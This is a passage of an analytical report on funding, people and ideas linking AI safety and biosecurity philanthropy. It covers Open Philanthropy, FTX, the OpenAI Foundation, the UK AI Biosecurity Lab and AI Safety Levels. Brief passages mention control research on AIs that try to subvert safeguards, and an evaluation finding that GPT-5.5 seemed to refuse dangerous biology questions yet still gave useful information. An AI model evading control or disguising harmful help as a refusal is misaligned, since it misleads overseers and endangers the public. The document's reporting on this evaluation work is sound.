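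The gap looks much wider across all donors. Coefficient estimates that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. A rough estimate that Open Philanthropy commissioned put all biosecurity philanthropy at about $1 billion a year, but most of that went to vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on infections, and only about 4%, or $40 million, went to the areas that matter most for GCBRs. By these estimates, donors would have spent 11 to 19 times as much on AI safety as on those areas. I would not rely on the exact multiple, because the two estimates use different methods and years.

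Governments spend far more than either, and nearly all of that money goes to biology. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* alone is a £1 billion investment. Biosecurity as a whole would therefore survive without Coefficient, but the part that deals with engineered pandemics might not. According to the commissioned estimate, which was made without much confidence, effective altruist donors supplied over 80% of the private money for GCBR work, and most of that came from Open Philanthropy.

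### Who receives it

On the AI side, one of the largest recipients is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. It compiles data on AI investment and computer chips for policymakers. Redwood Research, which develops methods for keeping an AI system under control even if the system tries to subvert them, has also received large grants. OpenAI received $30 million over three years starting in 2017, when it was still a non-profit.

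In biosecurity, Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017 and a larger grant in 2019. It also put $17.5 million into Sherlock Biosciences, which develops diagnostic tests. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Biosecurity Workshop* lists $6.53 million over three years for the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and $198,000 for a workshop that taught congressional staff about biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's AI safety and biosecurity programmes also pay for training and career changes, including policy fellowships.

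Some recipients belong to both fields. Good Ventures' list of grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness" includes $5.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, but labels the grant as work on risks from advanced AI. Coefficient has funded RAND, a much older American research institute, to study how to protect AI models from theft and to work on AI and biological weapons. The AI programme also supported LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions that evaluators use to test new models for biological risk before release.

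### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the two fields had a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had been involved in effective altruism since university and said he was making money to give it away. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, with AI and biological risk at the top of its list of interests. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

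FTX's biosecurity commitments included $10 million for Helix Nano, a company working on a vaccine against all variants of the COVID-19 virus. The Center for AI Safety received about $6.5 million from FTX. Bankman-Fried also backed Guarding Against Pandemics, a group run by his brother that lobbied Congress to spend more on pandemic prevention.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, unable to repay its customers, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Grantees who already had their money might have to return it, because the people managing a bankruptcy can try to recover earlier payments for creditors. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, said it would return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the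 charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruist projects, agreed to repay about $27 million.

Organisations in both fields lost promised FTX money in the same week and turned to the same remaining donor, Open Philanthropy. It paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism while it worked out what to do, but invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money.

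The lasting damage is harder to judge. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy, and the attention that followed brought AI safety new donors and government support. Biosecurity got no similar boost, and interest in pandemics was already fading as COVID-19 receded.

The other donors who fund both fields are smaller. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its 2025 round came to about $34 million, most of it for AI and a small share for biosecurity. Tallinn also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed too, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Sentinel Bio funds only biosecurity, including work on biological risks from AI.

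These philanthropists also invested in AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic the following year, and FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the stake for about $1.3 billion. The donors were therefore not fully independent of the AI industry, even well before AI companies began to give.

### Does concentrated funding narrow opinion?

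The FTX collapse is good evidence that relying on few donors makes organisations fail together. It is harder to test whether it also makes them think alike. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the culture of AI safety to a small circle of transhumanists and rationalists with close ties to major donors, and report the criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture". In an early example of these ties, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

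This history does not show that the money caused the uniformity, since like-minded people may have found each other first and then attracted a donor who agreed with them. But a funder can keep a field uniform by supporting people who share its assumptions, even if it never tells anyone what to write.

Government money should protect a wider range of views in biosecurity, but it does so less for catastrophic risks, because even long-established institutions that study them, such as the Johns Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, have taken money from Open Philanthropy. When these institutions agree with effective altruist organisations that engineered pandemics are important, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate funders.

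Coefficient accepts much of this. In its appeal for other donors, it says that it and Good Ventures provide a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and that others could correct its blind spots. It admits, for example, that it was slow to act on its own view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable. It also says some conservative groups might do helpful AI policy work but may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. A policy group's donors affect how politicians receive it, so European campaigners benefit from European funders, and conservative groups from conservative ones.

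Many of Coefficient's grantees want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their income, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one dollar more. Coefficient claims that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument for more donors does not depend on that estimate.

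Defenders of concentrated funding usually argue that few others were willing to pay. Before 2022, an organisation working on the worst pandemics or on misaligned AI often had to get money from Open Philanthropy or go without. If Good Ventures gave less to reduce its share, the field would shrink without becoming more varied. The field needs more donors, and the largest new ones so far are connected to AI companies.

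### Money from the AI industry

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 an agreement with regulators left it with a 26% stake in the company, then worth around $130 billion (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). It pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the pledge had no time frame and the foundation had granted only $7.6 million in 2024. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That is less than 1% of the stake's value, but about four times what Coefficient's biosecurity fund has given since it began.

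Only part of the $1 billion is for AI safety or biosecurity. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads the relevant programme, AI resilience. In June 2026 he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the programme. The grants cover cybersecurity, protection against engineered pandemics, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Coefficient runs AI safety and biosecurity as separate programmes, whereas the foundation has put both in one.

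Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added hydrants, circuit breakers and building codes. He writes that OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which he now considers only one part of the problem. In biology he favours pathogen-agnostic defences such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. Builders have to follow building codes, so the comparison also supports a stricter conclusion than the one he draws.

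SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* announced $17.2 million from the foundation for the non-profit's detection team. The team sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without deciding in advance which pathogens to look for. It wants to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to extend its swab programme to three more cities. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because the consumables are expensive, so raising its output takes money rather than free use of an AI model.

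OpenAI the company has separately invested in biodefence start-ups. In October 2025 it joined Lux Capital and Founders Fund in a $30 million investment in Valthos, which is building software to detect and respond to biological threats. The announcement didn't disclose OpenAI's share. The following month OpenAI led a $15 million round for Red Queen Bio, according to Code Mastery Centre's *OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (2025), a blog post that repeats the news. Red Queen Bio came out of Helix Nano, the vaccine company that the FTX Future Fund had backed. OpenAI will profit from these investments if demand for biodefence grows.

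The company also makes small grants. In August 2026 OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced awards to 14 projects. One went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which wants to make it easier to share information across borders about biological risks from AI. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research* reports that the 14 projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000, and that each can also receive up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The credits could have a total face value of up to $14 million.

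Google DeepMind has mostly offered expertise and tools. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government's statement, carried in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, lists the support. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models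 for biology, will collaborate on research and offer tools, with no stated value.

Adding these together to get a £300 million laboratory would be misleading, because a credit is a right to use the donor's product and probably costs the donor less than its list price. The laboratory cannot use credits to pay a virologist or run a clinical trial. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports Anthropic's contribution as £100 million in credits, but the government described it as "up to" that amount, including staff support and access. Even at full value, £100 million is about 1% of the more than $12 billion that Anthropic spent on operations the previous year, a figure from CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

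| Arrangement | Cash | Credits and other support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million in preparation in June 2026, across four areas | None announced |
| OpenAI, investment in Valthos | Undisclosed share of $30 million | None announced |
| OpenAI, investment in Red Queen Bio | Undisclosed share of $15 million | None announced |
| OpenAI, grants to 14 policy projects | $1 million in total | Up to $1 million in credits each |
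| UK government, AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | None announced |
| OpenAI, AI Biosecurity Lab | None announced | £100 million in credits, plus model access |
| Anthropic, AI Biosecurity Lab | None announced | Up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support |

The government set aside another £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, and it also wants philanthropists to contribute to the laboratory. If Coefficient or the OpenAI Foundation contributed, the laboratory would combine all the main kinds of funding in this area.

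### Companies that pay for defence against their own products

OpenAI accepts in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* that the capabilities that help scientists understand disease also have implications for biological security. A company in this position that pays for outbreak detection is paying to reduce a danger it may be increasing. Many economists would approve in principle, because they want whoever creates a risk to bear its cost. Under a tax or levy, though, a government would set the amount and choose how to spend it, whereas a company that gives voluntarily decides both and can stop whenever it likes.

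The most direct worry is that recipients will judge their donors too leniently. SecureBio is a good test because it also evaluates AI models for biological risk, including OpenAI's. It says the foundation's grant can pay only for detection, the evaluation team has separate leadership and budgets, and the grant places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. In April 2026, while the grant was still under discussion, the evaluation team examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reported that on several tests the model appeared to refuse dangerous questions but still gave useful information.

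That is real evidence of independence, but it comes from one case. People at SecureBio acknowledge that the greater danger is evaluators gradually becoming more generous. The OpenAI Foundation's money comes from its stake in OpenAI, and the two have almost the same board. In September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was joining its board, which adds a specialist in AI safety but does not separate the foundation from the company. Evaluators also have an older and closer financial tie to AI companies, which usually pay for evaluations of their own models. OpenAI, for example, covered SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 work.

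Another objection is that visible spending on defence gives companies political cover. A company could point to a grant for wastewater monitoring when legislators ask why it released a risky model. It could also relax its own safeguards because it believed society was better protected, but this seems less likely to matter at present. Early warning helps against only some kinds of attack and does not stop the first infections, and companies still have legal and reputational reasons to keep their safeguards. Political cover is harder to dismiss, since a grant of $17 million costs far less than delaying a major model.

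Company money may also favour some kinds of defence over others. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should give defenders an advantage, and offers vetted developers and US government partners access to the company's biology model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's credits for the British laboratory come through the same programme. This approach assumes that the models will exist and that the best response is to get them to the right people. An AI company has much less reason to fund someone who concludes that it should not build its next model.

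Defenders of company funding reply that society needs the protection whichever company creates the danger. They argue that OpenAI's competitors would continue if it stopped work, and that better outbreak detection would also help against natural diseases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument when the foundation announced its plans. Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion* reports that he said no company could sufficiently mitigate the new threats on its own. Governments could pay for all of this protection, but for years they funded little of the work on engineered pandemics.

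The companies also have access and knowledge that money cannot easily buy elsewhere. Only OpenAI can give a vaccine researcher access to a version of its model with fewer restrictions on biology, and its staff know more than outsiders about how its safeguards work. OpenAI made a similar point about AI safety when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said AI developers were uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, but that independent work remained essential. It also said its money would not influence which projects the institute selected.

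This is a strong argument for companies to share access and expertise, but a weaker one for letting them choose which defences to fund. The Alignment Project separates these roles by having a public body choose what to fund. The AI Biosecurity Lab partly separates them, because the government supplies all the announced cash and the laboratory is formally independent. But it will start with large amounts of credit from two companies, and if its researchers build their methods around those companies' models, it may have to pay for access when the credits run out. With enough unrestricted cash, it could use whichever model worked best, regardless of which companies had supported it.

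## People and organisations that work across both

Few people are experts in both machine learning and pathogens. Most of those who now work on the two together trained in one field, or in neither, and entered this work through a small set of fellowships, research institutes and government offices. Many of these depend on the same donors.

### How people enter

80,000 Hours covers AI and biology in the same collection of career guides, so a reader interested in one can easily come across the other. Its podcast also includes interviews about people's jobs. In one, Wiblin asked Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, to compare work in universities, think tanks, non-profits, national governments and international bodies.

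Open Philanthropy has paid for recruitment directly. It ran a "capacity building" programme to increase the number of people working to prevent global catastrophes, with a special focus on AI and biosecurity, and used it to look for possible partners, critics and grantees. Open Philanthropy previously called the team behind the programme "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal.

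Many of the newcomers are not scientists. *Call notes with SecureBio* (2024), from the donor-advisory group SoGive, describes the backgrounds of two of SecureBio's managers. Ben Mueller, now its executive director, had run strategy and operations at a financial technology company. Tiffany Tzeng had studied moral philosophy and managed products for an online furniture retailer, and her involvement in effective altruism led her to look for this kind of work. SecureBio's founder, Kevin Esvelt, by contrast, is a biologist who invented the CRISPR gene drive, a way to spread a genetic change through a wild population.

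*Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* announced a newer programme with places for at least 20 people in 2026 to work on defences such as respirators and clean indoor air. Its organisers expect AI to help attackers before it helps defenders, creating a dangerous period that would start within 3 to 15 years. They therefore describe biodefence as a hedge within AI safety. They want people who are good at logistics as well as researchers.

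### Six careers

Andrew Snyder-Beattie earned a doctorate in zoology at Oxford and spent five years at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he became director of research. He also completed the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a Johns Hopkins fellowship. According to Open Philanthropy's page *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, he developed programmes across the Oxford institute, including its biosecurity programme, before leading the funder's own biosecurity work.

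Jason Matheny has held senior posts in both fields. He has a master's degree in public health and a doctorate in economics from Johns Hopkins, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). UC San Diego's *Jason Matheny* lists jobs at the Center for Biosecurity and at Oxford before he became director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In government he sat on White House committees on AI and on biosecurity. He also co-led the national plan for AI research in 2016, according to *Jason Matheny* from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He then founded CSET, led technology and security policy at the White House, and became president of RAND in July 2022. In September 2023 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers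 took over Washington*.

Jaime Yassif has a doctorate in biophysics and started her career in government, at the US Defense Department, on a programme that helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons. Open Philanthropy then hired her to lead its biosecurity work. She was its first programme officer in the field, according to *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). She recommended and managed about $40 million in grants. NTI then hired her to carry out projects funded by a new $1.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy, as NTI announced at the time. She became a vice president there and stepped down at the end of 2025. She came to AI late in her career, but two of the three recent papers on NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* are about AI and biology.

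Jonas Sandbrink, who distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, studied medical sciences at Oxford and first researched vaccines. The European Leadership Network lists his later posts: the Future of Humanity Institute, the same Johns Hopkins fellowship as Snyder-Beattie, consulting for NTI, and a job as biological security adviser in the UK Cabinet Office. He also worked for Google DeepMind as a biosecurity adviser. He has since worked for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI companies' models, and contributed to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

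Jassi Pannu is a physician who trained at Stanford. She held positions at Google AI and the Future of Humanity Institute and advised a US commission on biodefence before joining the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2022 on a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy. She also took part in the Johns Hopkins leadership programme that year.

Richard Moulange came from the AI side, with a doctorate in machine learning, according to 80,000 Hours. He managed AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in January 2026 and later added a note that Moulange had gone on secondment to the UK government.

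Three of the six worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Matheny also spent time at Oxford. Three went through the Johns Hopkins fellowship. Four began in biology, medicine or public health and took up AI later, when it had become important to their subject. These six examples give little evidence of how common it is to move between the fields.

### How organisations divide the work

The Future of Humanity Institute employed philosophers, AI researchers and biosecurity researchers together until it closed in 2024. Bostrom directed it, and its staff mainly wrote papers. Its former staff now hold jobs at funders, think tanks and government bodies that did not exist, or did not work on AI, when the institute opened in 2005.

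RAND works on both subjects at a much larger scale, including through a centre on AI and security. Matheny could spend Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants for AI and biosecurity at his own discretion. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, using biosecurity as a main example. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Witnesses who testify about AI may bring up biology so often because a pathogen gives politicians something definite to fear.

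SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety at first divided their joint work by skill. In January 2024 SecureBio was developing ways to stop AI models from gaining dangerous abilities in biology, but it had only one software engineer. The Center for AI Safety therefore led on computing and deployment, and SecureBio supplied knowledge of pathogens. SecureBio also had a team lead, a policy scientist, a research assistant and outside contractors building tests of models' biological abilities. It could slow this work when money ran short and start again later.

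Two years later, SecureBio needed less outside help. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that its AI team tripled in size during 2025 and now includes specialists in virology, machine learning, software and policy. The team licenses its tests to several AI companies, has a research contract with the US government's AI testing centre, and takes part in a contract for the EU's AI Office. It also built an AI tool for SecureBio's detection team that picks out the most worrying genetic sequences for a person to review.

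NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security are older biosecurity organisations that added AI to their work. NTI concentrates on rules and agreements. It has argued, for example, that only vetted users should have access to the biological data most useful for designing pathogens. Both have hosted fellows from programmes that also place people in AI policy.

The UK AI Security Institute employs both AI researchers and biosecurity specialists inside government. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) put its technical team at more than 30 researchers in May 2024. By that April, it had tested models on chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity, safeguards and autonomy. Its team for chemical and biological risks now includes virologists, bacteriologists, machine learning engineers, behavioural scientists and people with long experience of weapons policy. Its summer 2026 job advertisement,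 *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, asks for someone who can train or adapt an AI model and judge whether its output makes biological sense. The researcher can arrange experiments with outside laboratories when computer results are not enough.

Such people are expensive to hire, and pay for the post can reach £145,000, made up of a £74,605 basic civil service salary and a technical allowance. The job also requires the highest common level of British security vetting, for which applicants typically need about ten years' residence in the country. That rules out many of the researchers who move freely between AI safety organisations.

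### How many people there are

Snyder-Beattie, speaking to Wiblin, put the number of people working on the worst biological cases at fewer than 100. The organisers of the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship cite an estimate of about 160 from Chris Bakerlee, another specialist in the field. For AI safety, the most recent detailed count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates the number of full-time-equivalent staff at each organisation.

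| Group | Source and date | Estimated full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case biological risks | Snyder-Beattie, August 2025 | Fewer than 100 |
| Existential risk from biology | Bakerlee, cited in 2026 | About 160 |
| Physical defences and detection for the worst cases | Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, 2026 | Possibly fewer than 30 |
| AI safety in 2022 | McAleese | 400 (300 technical, 100 other) |
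| AI safety in 2025 | McAleese | 1,100 (600 technical, 500 other) |

AI safety therefore has between 7 and 11 times as many people, and perhaps more, since a commenter told McAleese that he had missed dozens of organisations. But the comparison leaves out nearly all of ordinary biosecurity. Thousands of people work in public health agencies, defence laboratories and hospitals. Relatively few people in the broader field work specifically on catastrophic or engineered pandemics, according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*. The biosecurity figures count these specialists, so someone who improves hospital infection control might do a lot to limit such a pandemic without appearing in either estimate.

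### Fellowships in Washington

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to train and mentor 15 fellows and place them in full-time policy jobs in and around Washington. The whole grant is listed under both biosecurity and AI in the grant record (Open Philanthropy, 2022).

Ten of the fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Pannu is the only one whose published biography includes work in both fields. The others included a former Nvidia engineer in Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a lawyer specialising in weapons treaties at the Pentagon, and a researcher on algorithmic fairness at the Center for Democracy and Technology. The fellowship therefore did more to create contacts between the two fields than to produce people who knew both.

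The fellowship's organisers then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a separate non-profit and moved the programme there. A 1970 US law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Older programmes, such as TechCongress and the science fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also place technical staff in congressional offices.

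By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Others went to the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House, and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. One fellow, a data scientist at the Commerce Department, studied whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Many fellows later took permanent government jobs.

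### The Politico investigation

The Horizon fellowship became controversial on 13 October 2023, when Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main deputies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

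Bordelon connected these placements to Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security, and to its links with AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, for instance, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's four-person board. The article also described an April 2023 email to which Alstott attached a proposal for AI licensing. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

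Two critics in the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected to the network's priorities. They feared that Congress would focus its limited attention on speculative disasters instead of bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected instead to the funding arrangement, because he thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

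Those named mostly denied that the money influenced anyone's work:

- Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows. He rejected the idea that it or its grantees wanted to make money, and argued that strict rules would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals.
- Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about AI or steer fellows to particular offices.
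- RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions, and that Alstott had wanted his proposal kept private because it was unfinished.
- CSET said it had complete independence in its research, although Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.
- Heinrich's office said senior staff always supervised his fellow, and Young's said his fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy.

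The article gives strong evidence that one donor had paid for a large share of Washington's new AI expertise, but much less that the fellows changed legislation or favoured AI companies. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing. Alstott's email is the clearest example of lobbying for a policy, but he worked for RAND and was not a Horizon fellow. The companies also disagreed about licensing, which Sam Altman supported and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed.

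Fortune (2023) overstated the evidence when it summarised the story as an organisation "covertly" wielding influence. Open Philanthropy had published the names, employers and biographies of the first 15 fellows. One of them had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, which later joined other civil rights groups in a briefing for Congress on the harms of existing AI. Still, constituents would have struggled to find out who paid their senator's AI adviser. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure, which Horizon could have provided without giving up the programme.

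Zwetsloot's denial about screening also leaves out how the fellowship's description affects who applies. Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document welcomed ideological diversity and asked for no particular worldview. Even without a test of belief, a programme that describes itself this way will attract many applicants who already agree with the donor.

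Some effective altruists thought the article unfair. The opening post of *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* complained of insinuations about a shadowy network, but one commenter replied that the movement did need to discuss its funders' strategy of seeking influence inside AI companies. Hardly anyone on either side objected to the biosecurity placements, and Young's office even cited its fellow's work on biotechnology as a defence.

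### Benefits and costs

Defenders of the network can point out that governments and companies needed this expertise quickly and had little of it. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. Politico found that critics also blamed the shortage of technical staff for the network's growth. In 2025 SecureBio gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics, which several used to filter training data for new models. This required trust, because the companies had to share their plans and SecureBio had to share information that it would not publish. People who have worked on both sides can arrange such exchanges much faster than strangers could.

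The same closeness means that many people rely on the judgements of a few. In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra, in *Ajeya's quick takes*, suggested that many generalists should move from AI safety to biosecurity, where she thought there were more straightforward projects and far fewer people. She put existential risk from AI at 20–30%, but for biology she largely deferred to her colleague Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 1–3%. The Frontier Biodefense Fellowship also bases its case on his estimates, along with Bakerlee's head count. A reader who finds similar numbers in an interview, a forum post and a fellowship announcement may therefore mistake one person's estimate for three independent ones.

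One person who replied to Cotra had struggled to get anyone to explain what they were worried about, and found the answers implausible. Another replied that mirror bacteria were a concrete example. Secrecy makes the estimates hard to check and also keeps people out of the field. In the discussion of *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more*, one participant said there were few good ways into work on the worst biological cases because people already in the field worried about spreading dangerous information. Another agreed that this had "smothered a lot of talent development". AI safety has had no comparable obstacle, which may partly explain the difference in size between the two fields.

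Biosecurity is also more vulnerable to losing staff. Losing ten people to AI companies would shrink the group that Bakerlee counts by about 6%, but AI safety by less than 1%. In January 2024 SecureBio warned that companies might build their own safety teams instead of using independent ones, and that internal teams might do the job less well. SecureBio sells independent evaluations, so it had an interest in saying this. Nobody seems to have counted how many specialists have left for companies, and Sandbrink's career suggests that some of those who leave also do public work. A biologist employed by a company can help fix problems before a model is finished, but may be unable to criticise the company in public.

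Newcomers and established professionals have also had some trouble working together. SecureBio's managers told SoGive that most of the bioengineering industry and biotechnology research lacked a security mindset, and SoGive had heard the same from other biosecurity experts. When Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed established experts in 2017, many did not share the newcomers' focus on global catastrophe. Effective altruists who work in biosecurity have told newcomers to be careful about what they say and do, especially with experts from outside the movement, because the policy debate is more delicate than it looks from public sources.

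The two groups cooperate on particular projects. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) thanks Bakerlee alongside Gary Ackerman, who studies terrorism, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has written about why weapons programmes fail. GovAI also put the report through double-blind peer review, a practice more common among the professionals than on the forums where many of the newcomers started.

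## Ideas each field has taken from the other

AI companies have learned from people who work with dangerous biology to match their precautions to the level of danger, withhold some information, and check who their customers are. Biosecurity researchers have begun to borrow from AI safety by testing what AI models can do and trying to control the data that goes into them. The ideas changed as they moved between fields, because an AI model differs from a virus in how it spreads, who owns it, and how much people know about it.

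### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Laboratories in the United States match their precautions to four biosafety levels (BSLs), which federal health agencies set out in a manual first published in 1984. The level depends on the organism and the work planned with it, and determines the equipment, building and training that staff need. When Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it had modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on this system. The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

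| Level | Biosafety level | AI Safety Level, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill; work on an open bench | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program; no special measures |
| 2 | Microbes that cause disease of moderate severity; restricted access, and safety cabinets for some procedures | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful; refusal training and basic security |
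| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled; controlled airflow and stricter entry | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than with search engines and textbooks, or early signs of autonomy; expert attempts to break the safeguards, and security against non-state thieves |
| 4 | Life-threatening microbes, often without a vaccine or treatment; sealed suits or cabinets in an isolated area | Left undefined |

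In remarks for the Bletchley Park summit, Anthropic compared new AI models to cars that might unexpectedly develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Under its scheme, the company promised to take certain precautions if a model showed certain abilities. The precautions applied to possessing a model as well as using it, since a thief could misuse a stolen copy. Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet the required level of precaution.

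Biosafety levels are based on experience. Microbiologists know which organisms have infected laboratory workers and how badly, so they can usually choose a level before an experiment starts. Anthropic acknowledged that its higher AI safety levels would apply to systems nobody had yet built, and described the work as "building the airplane while flying it". It also had to infer danger from test results, and a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

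Containment also means something different for an AI company. A maximum-containment laboratory keeps its pathogens away from the public. An AI company keeps its model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, on its own computers, but it sells access to the model to anyone with an account. Many of the ASL precautions therefore concern how customers use the model.

When Anthropic adapted biosafety levels for AI, the biggest loss was outside enforcement. American funders can make biosafety rules a condition of a grant, and federal inspectors visit the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. Anthropic wrote its own levels, ran its own tests and decided what the results meant.

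### The first safeguards against biological misuse

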